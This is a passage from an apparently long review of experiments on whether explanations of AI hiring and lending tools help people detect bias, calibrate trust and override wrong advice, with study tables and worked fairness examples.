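Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Participants checked 16 CVs against a list of criteria for a head of quality management, so the task had a clear right answer. Half of the applicants met the criteria, and a quarter of the AI advice was wrong.

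Three of the experiments compared AI advice with and without an explanation, which was either a heatmap that coloured important words in the CV or a chart of how fully the applicant met each criterion. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. In these experiments, participants were right in 77% to 78% of cases when the advice was correct and 61% to 63% when it was wrong. People with no advice got 71% to 73% right, so wrong advice was worse than none. Cecil and colleagues found that explanations did not make people less likely to follow wrong advice, even though they could check it against the CV and the criteria.

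An earlier Austrian experiment by Thalmann, Malin and colleagues (2021) had more success with a different kind of explanation. For *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Personalauswahl*, a report for the country's employment service, they asked 60 people to select candidates using a dashboard with planted errors. Some participants first read how the dashboard worked and what mistakes it might make. They scored 16.6 out of 20 for their selections, compared with 13.0 for people who got no special introduction, and spent more time and looked at more pages before deciding. They did not trust the dashboard any more or less.

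Like Kalff and Simbeck's general criteria, this introduction described the tool as a whole, but it may have worked because it also gave people a reason to check the results. However, each group had only about 20 people, and most were psychology students with no experience of selecting staff, so an employer should test the approach on its own recruiters before relying on it.

Explanations of a rank also assume that the rank is meaningful. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a commercial hiring platform by repeatedly hiding random parts of candidates' profiles and scoring them again. Most candidates' possible ranks overlapped so much that the tool could not reliably distinguish them. For a payroll job, the usual ranking and one based on average rank had an overlap of 0.25. With 50 names on each list, only 20 of the 80 different candidates appeared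 on both. A detailed reason for placing someone 30th instead of 50th could therefore be explaining a difference that is only noise, although how unstable a ranking looks depends partly on how much of each profile the researchers hide.

Nair and colleagues showed 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers a prototype that displays this uncertainty. The group liked the idea, but one person warned that users might blame the candidate for the program's uncertainty. The session was a discussion, so it did not test whether users would do this.

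Employers can learn little from other recent work about which explanations recruiters understand. Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026), in *AI no matter what?*, studied recruiters' attitudes and found that transparency is central to their trust. That gives vendors a reason to add explanations even if recruiters misunderstand them. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable person–job recommendations*, reviewed 85 studies and gave counterfactual methods the highest score on a technical measure combining explainability and performance. The HR managers' results with the "what if" column suggest that such a score does not reliably predict what people will understand. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls for testing whether explanations help people detect errors, not only whether users prefer them. Judging by the titles in RecSys in HR's *Accepted papers* for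 2026, nobody presented such a test at that year's workshop. Kalff and Simbeck's study and Schellingerhout and colleagues' study had both appeared at earlier editions.

### Why Clara is third, and whether women rank lower

An HR manager could fully understand why Clara ranks third and still not know whether the tool treats women fairly. Suppose Clara has only three years of work experience because she spent five years at home with her children. It would be true that she ranks third because of her work experience, and that five more years of it would put her first. But neither explanation shows how many other women rank lower for the same reason, or whether experience beyond three years makes anyone better at the job.

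The general criteria come closest to being useful here, because they apply to every candidate. A manager who reads that the tool rewards long experience might ask how it affects people with career breaks, but would need figures for whole groups to answer that question. Kalff and Simbeck's participants also gave the fewest correct answers when the explanation they saw was the general criteria.

Those figures also have to reflect rank, as the Danish recruiters pointed out. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a measure called exposure, which gives more weight to higher places. Suppose a list ranks five men above five equally qualified women. If each place's weight is 1 divided by its rank, the women get 22% of the exposure, although they make up half the list. The dashboard could explain each person's place clearly and accurately without showing this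 disparity.

A clear explanation can also pass on an old bias. The 2025 study *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* used hiring decisions. In one of its sample explanations, the AI recommends against hiring a candidate because the company once turned down someone with the same experience and a better education. This explanation is easy to follow, but it is only as good as the earlier decision. The Dutch professionals had the same worry about past committees.

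One version of the explanation in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* (2022) showed people managing applications how the system weighed candidates' attributes, including sensitive ones. This could reveal whether a tool marks candidates down directly for their age or sex, but not whether it does so indirectly by penalizing career breaks.

Kalff and Simbeck's method could test whether HR managers recognise this limit. Researchers would add the statement "The tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men", for which the right answer is "you can't tell" on all four dashboards. If more people answered "no" after seeing an explanation, the explanation would have falsely reassured them about fairness.

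## How explanations of single decisions affect perceived bias and trust

An explanation of one decision can't establish whether a tool treats groups fairly, but people use such explanations to judge this anyway. In the largest study of these judgments, people who better understood a biased tool trusted it less, apparently because they were more likely to see the bias. The explanations in that study listed sex among the tool's inputs. But a tool can disadvantage women without using sex as an input, and the same kind of explanation could then make it look fair.

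### Four styles of explanation

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four ways of explaining a decision to the person it affects. A rejected job applicant might see them like this:

| Style | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Work experience: −3. Skill match: +2. |
| Sensitivity | With two more years of experience, you would have been selected. |
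| Case-based | A past applicant much like you left within a year. |
| Demographic | 30% of people with your level of experience did well in this job. |

Input influence is a feature-importance explanation, and sensitivity is a counterfactual one.

In each of the researchers' stories, a computer made a decision that was bad for someone, such as refusing them a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the result.

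In the first of three studies, 19 people thought aloud about 15 cases each. Some objected to judging anyone by statistics about other people, which one participant called "reducing a human being to a percentage". Others cared whether the person could have done anything differently. Sensitivity explanations suited this second group because they named a change that would have helped, while demographic explanations offered nothing to act on.

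In the second study, 325 people online each saw 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style made little difference to their ratings. In the third, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. But these people rated the process as less fair with case-based explanations than with sensitivity-based ones. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly stop noticing it and concentrate on the case.

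A rejected job seeker will usually get one explanation at most, so the second study is the better guide to how they would react. An HR manager comparing several vendors' products is more like the participants who saw all four styles. Neither study can show which style helps people judge fairness correctly, because the researchers invented the decisions and did not make some fairer than others.

### Judging a model with a known bias

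Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used the same four styles to explain predictions from real models, so they could check whether people's fairness ratings reflected an actual bias. They built two models from the COMPAS data on reoffending. In the first, trained on the raw data, being African American raised a defendant's predicted risk, with a weight of 0.177 (zero means no effect). For the second, they adjusted the data before training, which reduced the weight to −0.036.

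Each of 160 crowdworkers saw six predictions from one of the models, all explained in the same style. They rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. In two of the six cases, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the raw model's prediction.

On average, participants rated the adjusted model as fairer than the raw one (p = 0.03) and the two race-dependent cases as less fair than the other four (p < 0.001). The difference in ratings between the race-dependent cases and the others was largest when participants saw sensitivity explanations of the raw model. For the race-dependent cases, these explanations stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. Input influence explanations showed that race had some weight in general, but participants had to infer whether it had decided a particular case.

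About a third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral fact to use, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair. Someone can therefore see how a tool uses race and still perceive no bias. This result is less certain than the others because the group had about 53 people, spread over eight versions of the experiment. Dodge and colleagues also asked participants for their views on using race after they had judged the six cases, so the explanations may have influenced those views.

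Case-based explanations again tended to get the lowest ratings, although the differences were not quite statistically significant. One participant complained that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended. The complaint was reasonable, because in 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people in the data had done what the model predicted. Case-based explanations show when a prediction has such weak support, while the other styles can make it look well founded, so the lower ratings may partly reflect better judgement by participants.

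### People like decisions that favour them

Participants in both studies judged decisions about other people, whereas those in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) judged a decision about themselves. The researchers told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that a new algorithm would decide who qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Participants first saw the algorithm's error rates by sex, age and race. In the biased version, for example, the error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Participants then learned whether they had passed, which the researchers had decided at random.

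In 579 usable responses, failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while seeing unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. This doesn't prove that people care more about their own result than about bias in general, since a wider gap in error rates might have had a larger effect. Participants also couldn't tell from the error rates whether the mistakes helped or harmed the groups.

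Failing may also have given some people evidence against the algorithm. Most expected to pass, and those who knew their work was good had reason to suspect a mistake. This suspicion would have lowered their fairness ratings, because the scale included statements about whether the process would make mistakes and lead to great hiring decisions. But people who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings after failing, so disappointed expectations can't be the whole explanation.

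An employer that surveys applicants about its hiring tool should therefore compare people who got the same result. In the 200-applicant example, the tool selects 52% of men and 31% of women. If rejection lowers an applicant's rating of the tool by one point, women's average rating will be 0.21 points lower than men's even if nobody has noticed a bias.

### Six charts of one biased model

Unlike the studies above, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested how well participants understood the model, and it measured perceived bias and trust in the same people. The researchers recruited 818 participants online, about three-quarters of whom had at most a beginner's knowledge of machine learning.

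The participants saw seven scenarios in which a model recommended approving or refusing a loan. The model based each recommendation on the applicant's age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. Three scenarios showed men, three showed women, and one compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations. On test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.06.

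In the first part of the research, 438 people each saw one of six charts, made with five explanation methods:

- SHAP starts from a base prediction and shows how much each fact raises or lowers it, either as a stack of arrows (a waterfall plot) or along a single bar (a force plot).
- LIME makes small changes to an applicant's data, fits a simple formula to the model's responses and draws each fact's weight as a bar.
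- ELI5 lists each fact's contribution in a table, with green for facts that raise the score and red for facts that lower it.
- Anchors gives a rule, such as "if the applicant has a degree and works over 40 hours, the model almost always approves".
- Ceteris-Paribus profiles are graphs, one for each fact, of how the prediction would change if only that fact changed.

Participants had to say what the model would recommend, which fact mattered most and which facts pushed the recommendation towards "yes" or "no". Kaufman and colleagues added up the correct answers to get a comprehension score. The average scores were:

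| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four charts with high comprehension scores directly show how much each fact counted and in which direction, while readers of the other two have to work this out. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which were not designed to show which fact matters most. About two-thirds of LIME's score came from the question about which facts pushed the recommendation which way, so the ranking mainly reflects how clearly each chart shows this.

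### Why better understanding went with lower trust

Across these participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28. To find out why, Kaufman and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the link between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that does not. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the part that runs through perceived bias:

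0.27 × −2.35 ≈ −0.63.

Someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would therefore have about six points less trust by this route. The remaining direct link between comprehension and trust was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, so people who understood the model better trusted it less only to the extent that they also saw more bias.

This analysis can't establish causation. People who already distrusted the model might have been readier to call it biased. The bias and trust scales also overlap. Participants scored higher on perceived bias if they denied that the model used all the facts it should, so someone who simply wanted to see the applicant's credit history would have counted as perceiving bias. That person would probably also have doubted the model's accuracy, which was part of the trust scale.

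The result is compatible with the finding by Binns and colleagues that participants rated a process as fairer when they said they understood it (a correlation of 0.40). Those participants reported subjective understanding, which correlated only weakly with objective understanding in the loan study (0.33) and slightly more weakly in the FairAware study. A person can feel that a decision makes sense, and approve of it for that reason, without understanding what the model did.

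Self-interest mattered here too. Participants trusted the model far more, and perceived less bias, when they thought it would give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one. Wang and colleagues assigned passes and failures at random, but these participants formed their own expectations, so their trust in the model may have shaped what they expected.

### Changing one thing at a time

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three controlled experiments to test for cause and effect, with about 75 people seeing each version of a chart. In the first, some users of the Ceteris-Paribus graphs saw the prediction and each fact's contribution as printed values. In the second, everyone saw a new chart that combined the clearest elements of the others, but some saw it with the biased model and some with a fairer one. The researchers had trained the fairer model to approve people at similar rates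 regardless of sex or age, which reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%.

In the third experiment, all participants saw the biased model. One version of the chart added Ceteris-Paribus graphs that appeared when people pointed at a fact. The other version was simpler and had no numbered axes. The next table shows the effect of each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

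| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| More complex chart, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment supports the idea that understanding a biased model lowers trust in it. In the second, trust rose when the model was fairer. In the third, the more complex chart raised trust almost half as much as the fairer model had, although the model was as biased as before and people understood it nearly as well.

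The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels imply, especially for the third experiment. Kaufman and colleagues report every one of these differences as statistically significant, including the 0.07. With 75 people in each group, a difference of 0.20 would normally have a p-value of around 0.2, but they report a p-value below 0.001. Their tests probably treated each person's answers to the seven scenarios as if they came from different people. This would exaggerate the certainty, because one person's answers tend to be alike. The changes in comprehension in the first experiment and in trust in the second are still large enough to be convincing. The effect of redesigning the chart needs to be tested again with more people.

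### Lower trust can be the right response

Of the six charts, Ceteris-Paribus profiles produced the highest trust. But the people who saw them had the second-lowest comprehension score and perceived the least bias in a model that approved men 17 times as often as women. The explanation had failed to show them the bias, so high trust is a poor guide for an employer choosing among explanations.

Explanations should lead people to trust a fair model more than a biased one. Lowering trust in general is not enough, since a person who distrusts every tool will reject the fair ones too. The second experiment found this difference in trust with a clear chart, but did not repeat the comparison with an unclear one. Testing both models with both kinds of chart would show whether clearer explanations help people tell a fair model from a biased one or only make them more suspicious.

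### Hiding a bias without lying

A designer can make bias harder to see even when every number shown is accurate. The two SHAP charts contain the same information, and comprehension scores were similar for both, but people who saw the waterfall plot perceived less bias and had more trust than those who saw the force plot. The researchers do not report a separate test of this pair, so the difference is only suggestive.

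The law-graduate experiment by Correll and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Its program predicted failure for every Black man and nobody else. Along with the predictions, some participants saw accuracy statistics, graphs of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar past candidates, all of them accurate. These participants went along with 83% of the program's predictions, compared with 70% among participants who saw only basic information. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8.

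Each addition was misleading. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the program's 93.7% accuracy was less impressive than it sounded. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the program's predictions for them, which hid the fact that the program predicted every Black man would fail. The graphs of grades suggested that the program used grades, but it ignored them.

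People who saw the extra information rated the program as fairer with respect to race, but their ratings of gender bias and of bias in general were not significantly different.

This result is consistent with the loan study, even though more information raised trust in one study and lowered it in the other. The printed values in the loan study showed how the model used sex, whereas the additions to the law-graduate display showed nothing about how the program used race or gender. People therefore got a more impressive explanation of the law-graduate program without understanding it better.

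### A tool that never sees an applicant's sex

The loan model was an easy case because the chart showed sex separately. If a developer removes sex from a hiring tool, the tool becomes fair by the definition that computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", given in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this approach ineffective because other facts can stand in for the removed attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists postcodes, surnames and occupations among such facts.

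Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 10 of the men and 50 of the women have had a career break. The tool selects 60% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one, whatever their sex. It therefore selects 54 + 1 = 55 men and 30 + 5 = 35 women. The gap in selection rates is 20 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.64, so the tool fails both demographic parity and the four-fifths rule.

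A LIME or SHAP chart for a rejected woman would show a long bar for her career break and no bar for sex. As with Clara's ranking, an HR manager could understand this chart fully, and answer all of the loan study's comprehension questions correctly, without knowing that the tool selects far fewer women. The manager might guess if she knew that women take more career breaks. But if the tool combined several facts that each revealed only a little about sex, she would probably miss the problem even then, because no single bar would look suspicious.

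Sensitivity explanations would be especially misleading here, although they were best at exposing the direct use of race in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues. The statement "The result would be the same if you were a man" would be true for every applicant, as long as changing the recorded sex left the career break in place.

The tool may be fair despite the gap, because the employer might have good evidence that recent experience matters in this job. But a manager who sees no sign of the gap has no reason to ask for that evidence.

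The loan model could have had the same problem. Two of its other inputs, occupation and weekly hours, probably differ between men and women. If Kaufman and colleagues had removed sex and retrained the model, much of the gap in approvals might have remained, but participants would have lost the clearest sign of it.

### A fairer model that lists sex

People who check whether a model uses sex as an input can also end up rejecting a fairer model. Kaufman and colleagues found that some participants called the fairer loan model discriminatory only because it used sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants considered the model they saw discriminatory, regardless of which one it was. The researchers suggest that these participants may have felt excluded because the data included only two sexes.

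Some of these people may have answered correctly, because the question was whether the model "includes potentially discriminating factors", and sex is such a factor even if the model gives it hardly any weight. Others may believe that a lender should never consider sex, which was also a popular principle in Burda and van Otterloo's hiring survey. They would have a real objection to the fairer model's use of sex, which is different from objecting that it approves too few women.

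The two loan models and the invented hiring tool show how little the list of inputs reveals about group results:

| | Is sex an input? | Selected or approved |
|---|---|---|
| Original loan model | Yes, with a large effect | 24% of men, 1.4% of women |
| Fairer loan model | Yes, with little effect | Similar rates, by design |
| Hiring tool that uses career breaks | No | 55% of men, 35% of women |

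Someone who judged by the inputs alone would wrongly reject both loan models and wrongly accept the hiring tool. Printing the group rates next to each explanation would correct both mistakes. Of the four explanation styles that Binns and colleagues tested, the demographic one comes closest to this, but it would have to report the tool's own decisions. The version that Dodge and colleagues used instead gave the share of each race who had reoffended according to the data, which could make a biased model's predictions look justified.

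## Whether fairness information changes hiring decisions

A hiring manager who rightly judges a tool unfair may still follow its recommendations, so researchers studying decisions have to record whom people select. Studies that did this found that biased advice strongly influenced people's choices and that explanations sometimes made the results less equal. Changing the order in which employers saw candidates had a clearer effect.

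### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

Reliance is whether people follow or override a tool's recommendations. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) distinguish this behavior from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a tool and still follow it to save time.

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the correct recommendations and overrides the wrong ones. How often someone follows recommendations doesn't measure this. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and a recruiter follows 80% of its advice. All her decisions are correct if she overrides only the mistakes, but only 60% are correct if she follows every mistake and overrides only good advice.

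Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. A tool selects all 10 qualified men, 4 unqualified men and only 6 of the 10 qualified women. The table shows the results if a recruiter follows all 40 of the tool's recommendations, or overrides four of them in different ways.

| What the recruiter does | Men / women selected | Impact ratio | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
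| Follows every recommendation | 14 / 6 | 0.43 | 32 of 40 |
| Adds the 4 qualified women the tool rejected | 14 / 10 | 0.71 | 36 of 40 |
| Adds 4 unqualified women the tool rejected | 14 / 10 | 0.71 | 28 of 40 |
| Removes 4 qualified women the tool selected | 14 / 2 | 0.14 | 28 of 40 |

Relying more or less on the recommendations can therefore move the impact ratio in either direction, and a higher ratio can come with better or worse decisions. If a recruiter began to follow every recommendation, the ratio would become 0.43, which would be a decrease if they had been adding women and an increase if they had been removing them. Researchers have to check which recommendations people override, and for which candidates.

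### Biased advice without an explanation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen invented CVs for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The candidates were all men, and their names and club memberships suggested their race. Other people had rated their work histories as similarly good, so race should have made little difference to who got an interview.

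The researchers simulated the advice. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which real language models had preferred white candidates in a screening test, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the tool recommended either all the white candidates and nobody else, or the opposite.

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the tool gave biased advice, they favoured the same group as the tool up to 90% of the time. The trade publication HR Dive reports that people's choices matched moderately biased advice and were only slightly less biased than severely biased advice.

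The candidates were about equally good, so these participants could reasonably use the tool's advice to break ties. But in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, where assessments of the CVs could be right or wrong, people also followed wrong advice, so tie-breaking can't be the whole explanation. Wilson and colleagues' participants also saw only a few candidates per tool. A recruiter who used the same tool for months would have more chance to notice a pattern, but also more time to get used to it.

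Participants' previous hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis. Even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant sometimes followed its bias, so people may overestimate their own independence. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) examines how recruiters who use generative AI perceive and misperceive their own agency.

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers who ran the CV experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are inadequate. The experiment is good evidence against a rule that requires only a human decision-maker. It is weaker evidence against the EU's AI Act, which also requires the person overseeing the tool to have competence and training, because participants received no fairness figures or instruction in how the tool might fail.

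People who use a biased tool don't always adopt its bias. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers eight real biographies without names and asked them to pick the four people in a given occupation, such as the surgeons in a group of surgeons and physicians. Some worked alone, while others got advice from a neural network, a simpler program that relied on which words appeared in the text, or a random process.

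The next table shows the percentage of women in the occupation whom people or programs correctly picked, minus the same percentage for men. A positive number favours women, and equal opportunity requires a difference of zero.

| | Paralegals | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 | −6 |
| Word-based program alone | +23 | −16 |
| People advised by it | +15 | −16 |
| Neural network alone | +11 | −7 |
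| People advised by it | +3 | −3 |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13 |

People using the neural network were less biased than either the network or people working alone. People using the word-based program were more biased than people working alone, but also more accurate. They found 74% of the surgeons, compared with 68% for people using the network and 61% for people working alone. When the advice about surgeons was wrong, people followed it 81% of the time if it came from the word-based program and 65% if it came from the network.

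Peng and colleagues suggest that people followed the word-based program more because they found it easier to understand. That is a guess, since participants saw only its recommendations, in the same format as the network's. Random advice can't make people prefer male surgeons, yet people who got it favoured men by 13 points (last row of the table), so some of the differences between the programs may be noise. Still, an employer who has tested only the tool doesn't know how biased its recruiters' decisions will be when they use it.

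### The argument that explanations expose unfair advice

Supporters of explanations hope that they will help people resist biased advice. The argument has four steps:

1. The explanation shows that the tool relies on something unfair.
2. The person notices.
3. The person overrides the recommendations that are wrong for this reason.
4. The decisions become fairer.

Research on AI advice in general gives reason to doubt that fairness information improves hiring decisions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that studies have mostly failed to confirm that explanations make reliance more appropriate. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), many studies found that explanations made reliance less appropriate.

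Schoeffer and colleagues tested the argument with 600 crowdworkers, who read 14 biographies, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and earned a bonus for accurate answers. The AI's advice was wrong in six cases, all in line with stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Everyone got the same advice, but the explanations differed. Some people saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband", some saw highlighted words related to the work, such as "faculty", and some saw no highlighting.

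People who saw the gendered words rated the AI as less fair than people who saw the work-related words. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?* from the McCombs School of Business. But the extra overrides were no more accurate. This group labelled more women as professors, whether or not the women were professors, and the gap in error rates between men and women narrowed. People who saw the work-related words made more stereotyped decisions and the gap widened, although the AI gave both groups identical advice.

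Overriding the AI can reduce a gap even if the person has no skill at spotting mistakes, as the set of biographies shows. The AI labelled six women as teachers, but three of them were professors. Someone who overrode two of these six labels at random would, on average, correct one mistake and make another. Accuracy would stay the same, but the share of female professors mislabelled would fall from three in four to two in four, while the share for male professors would stay at zero. With a more accurate tool, the same random overriding would lower accuracy on average.

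The loan experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* tested whether explanations also expose a bias that works through a stand-in for sex. Its 350 crowdworkers predicted whether applicants would repay, with advice from models biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's sex. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. Among the first ten applicants, the models predicted repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of about 0.67.

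Participants' decisions were more equal than the models' in every version of the experiment, but a feature-importance chart lowered the ratio of women to men they approved. The ratio fell by 0.13 when participants saw applicants' sex and by 0.10 when they saw the university. Participants who saw applicants' sex were much more likely to call the model unfair if they had the chart, yet they still approved fewer women. The chart did not help those who saw the university notice the bias. Some treated it as evidence about the colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

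| | Biographies, gendered words | Loans, sex | Loans, university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation expose the unfair basis? | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Do people notice? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do they override more of the stereotyped or biased advice? | Yes | No | No |
| Do men and women get more equal results? | Yes | No | No |
| Are decisions more accurate? | No | Yes, by 4 points | Yes, by 2 points |

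The argument fails at a different point in each column. With the biographies, people reacted to the bias but couldn't tell which advice was wrong. When the bias concerned applicants' sex, they noticed it but went along with it. They didn't notice the bias concerning the university.

The gains in accuracy make the loan result harder to interpret. To imitate historically biased records, the researchers had assigned sexes to real borrowers so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. Measured against those records, following the biased model made decisions more accurate. A lender who considered such records sound could call the change better reliance on the model.

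### Better disclosures and training

Defenders of explanations can reply that these participants got a chart without the facts they needed to interpret it, and the second half of the loan experiment gives that reply some support. Participants learned that the model had approved women at about 65% of the men's rate, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also got a chart of how strongly each one was associated with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the change in the ratio of women's to men's approvals, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

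| What participants learned | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model's bias (sex visible) | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Model's bias (university visible) | +0.04 | +0.10* |
| Model's bias and the universities' link with sex | +0.06 | +0.16* |

This study comes close to testing whether seeing a fairness metric changes people's decisions. The metric alone had no significant effect, although with groups of about 50 people the study could have missed a modest one. For their decisions to change, people needed to know both that the model was biased and how the bias entered a particular recommendation.

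The rise of 0.16 starts from the lower ratio that the explanations had produced. With the explanations and both disclosures, participants' ratio was only 0.03 higher than with neither explanations nor disclosures, and the difference was not significant. The disclosures therefore seem mainly to have reversed the drop caused by the explanations. Part of the rise may also be due to practice or to the questions about the model's fairness that participants had just answered, since nobody judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure.

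Some of the remaining problems look fixable. Several participants couldn't remember which universities were women's colleges, and a label on each profile would have solved that. Others trusted the model despite the warning, and a clearer label wouldn't change the mind of the one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth the effort of engaging with it, and reports situations in which explanations did reduce overreliance, meaning agreement with wrong advice. Wilson and colleagues cite this work as showing that explanations are more valuable when tasks are difficult. This is a reasonable defence of using explanations to catch individual mistakes, but a weaker defence of using them to catch bias against a group.

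The evidence on training is also encouraging but limited. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. The test measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories, here race and status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied racial stereotypes, such as a Black candidate for a high-status job.

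This doesn't show that the effect would last until the next vacancy. Choosing such candidates also doesn't necessarily correct a tool's bias, since the tool might already favour them. A warning about the particular tool seems better suited to correcting its bias. Thalmann and colleagues tested an introduction that explained what mistakes their dashboard might make, and it improved people's selections.

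### Changing the ranking instead

An employer can also benefit from a fairer tool without noticing anything about it. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, recruited 1,079 crowdworkers to play employers on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. For each of three jobs, participants ranked their top four choices from ten profiles, seven of men and three of women.

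Some people saw the profiles in TaskRabbit's own order, with most of the women near the bottom. Others saw them in random order or in a "fair" order that put the women second, fourth and sixth. The researchers did not tell anyone that an order was fair. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| | First choice: TaskRabbit / random / fair | All four choices: TaskRabbit / random / fair |
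|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 / 22.0 / 27.7 | 23.3 / 27.3 / 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 / 22.3 / 28.7 | 29.9 / 30.5 / 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 / 24.5 / 27.8 | 28.5 / 31.3 / 32.9 |

The fair order had a large effect on first choices, which matter most when an employer hires one person, but a much smaller effect on who made the list of four. Random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from no longer putting the women at the bottom.

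The benefit also depended on the candidates. When the women's profiles were similar to the men's but TaskRabbit had ranked the women last, the fair order raised their share of choices from about 18% to 24%, averaged over the three jobs. When the women already had attractive profiles, their share rose only from about 46% to 47%. Job stereotypes also mattered. When Sühr and colleagues swapped the sexes on the profiles, so that three men competed with seven women, the men got 30.9% of choices for moving assistance in the fair order, more than women had got in the same position. For event staffing they got 27.6%, less than women had got.

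Some participants had their own ideas of fairness. Sühr and colleagues read a sample of longer written answers and report that 12.4% of these participants deliberately tried to enforce gender parity, while 35% preferred to treat similar individuals alike regardless of gender. The 12.4% is best read as about one in eight, because they describe the sample as 100 answers, which could only give a whole percentage. People who write long answers may also have thought more about fairness than the rest. In the full survey, 59% to 67% of participants, depending on the job, said they had not considered gender at all.

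A person who wants parity can also undo or exaggerate the effect of a fair ranking. For example, choosing two men and two women from this list selects 29% of the men and 67% of the women. Some participants favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another, so their choices would look biased in a single vacancy but might not across all three.

### What recruiters did with real vacancies

Crowdworkers judged the biographies, loans and TaskRabbit profiles, and Wilson and colleagues' participants screened invented CVs. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses real recruiters' work on 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish agency, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, recruiters received a list of 100 recommended candidates. They could check the list and then run their own searches, or skip it and only search. The search results hid candidates' names,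 photos and gender.

For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom the tool recommended or recruiters contacted by the same share for men. These are the averages:

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Tool's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after checking the list | 0.854 |
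| – from the list itself | 0.791 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

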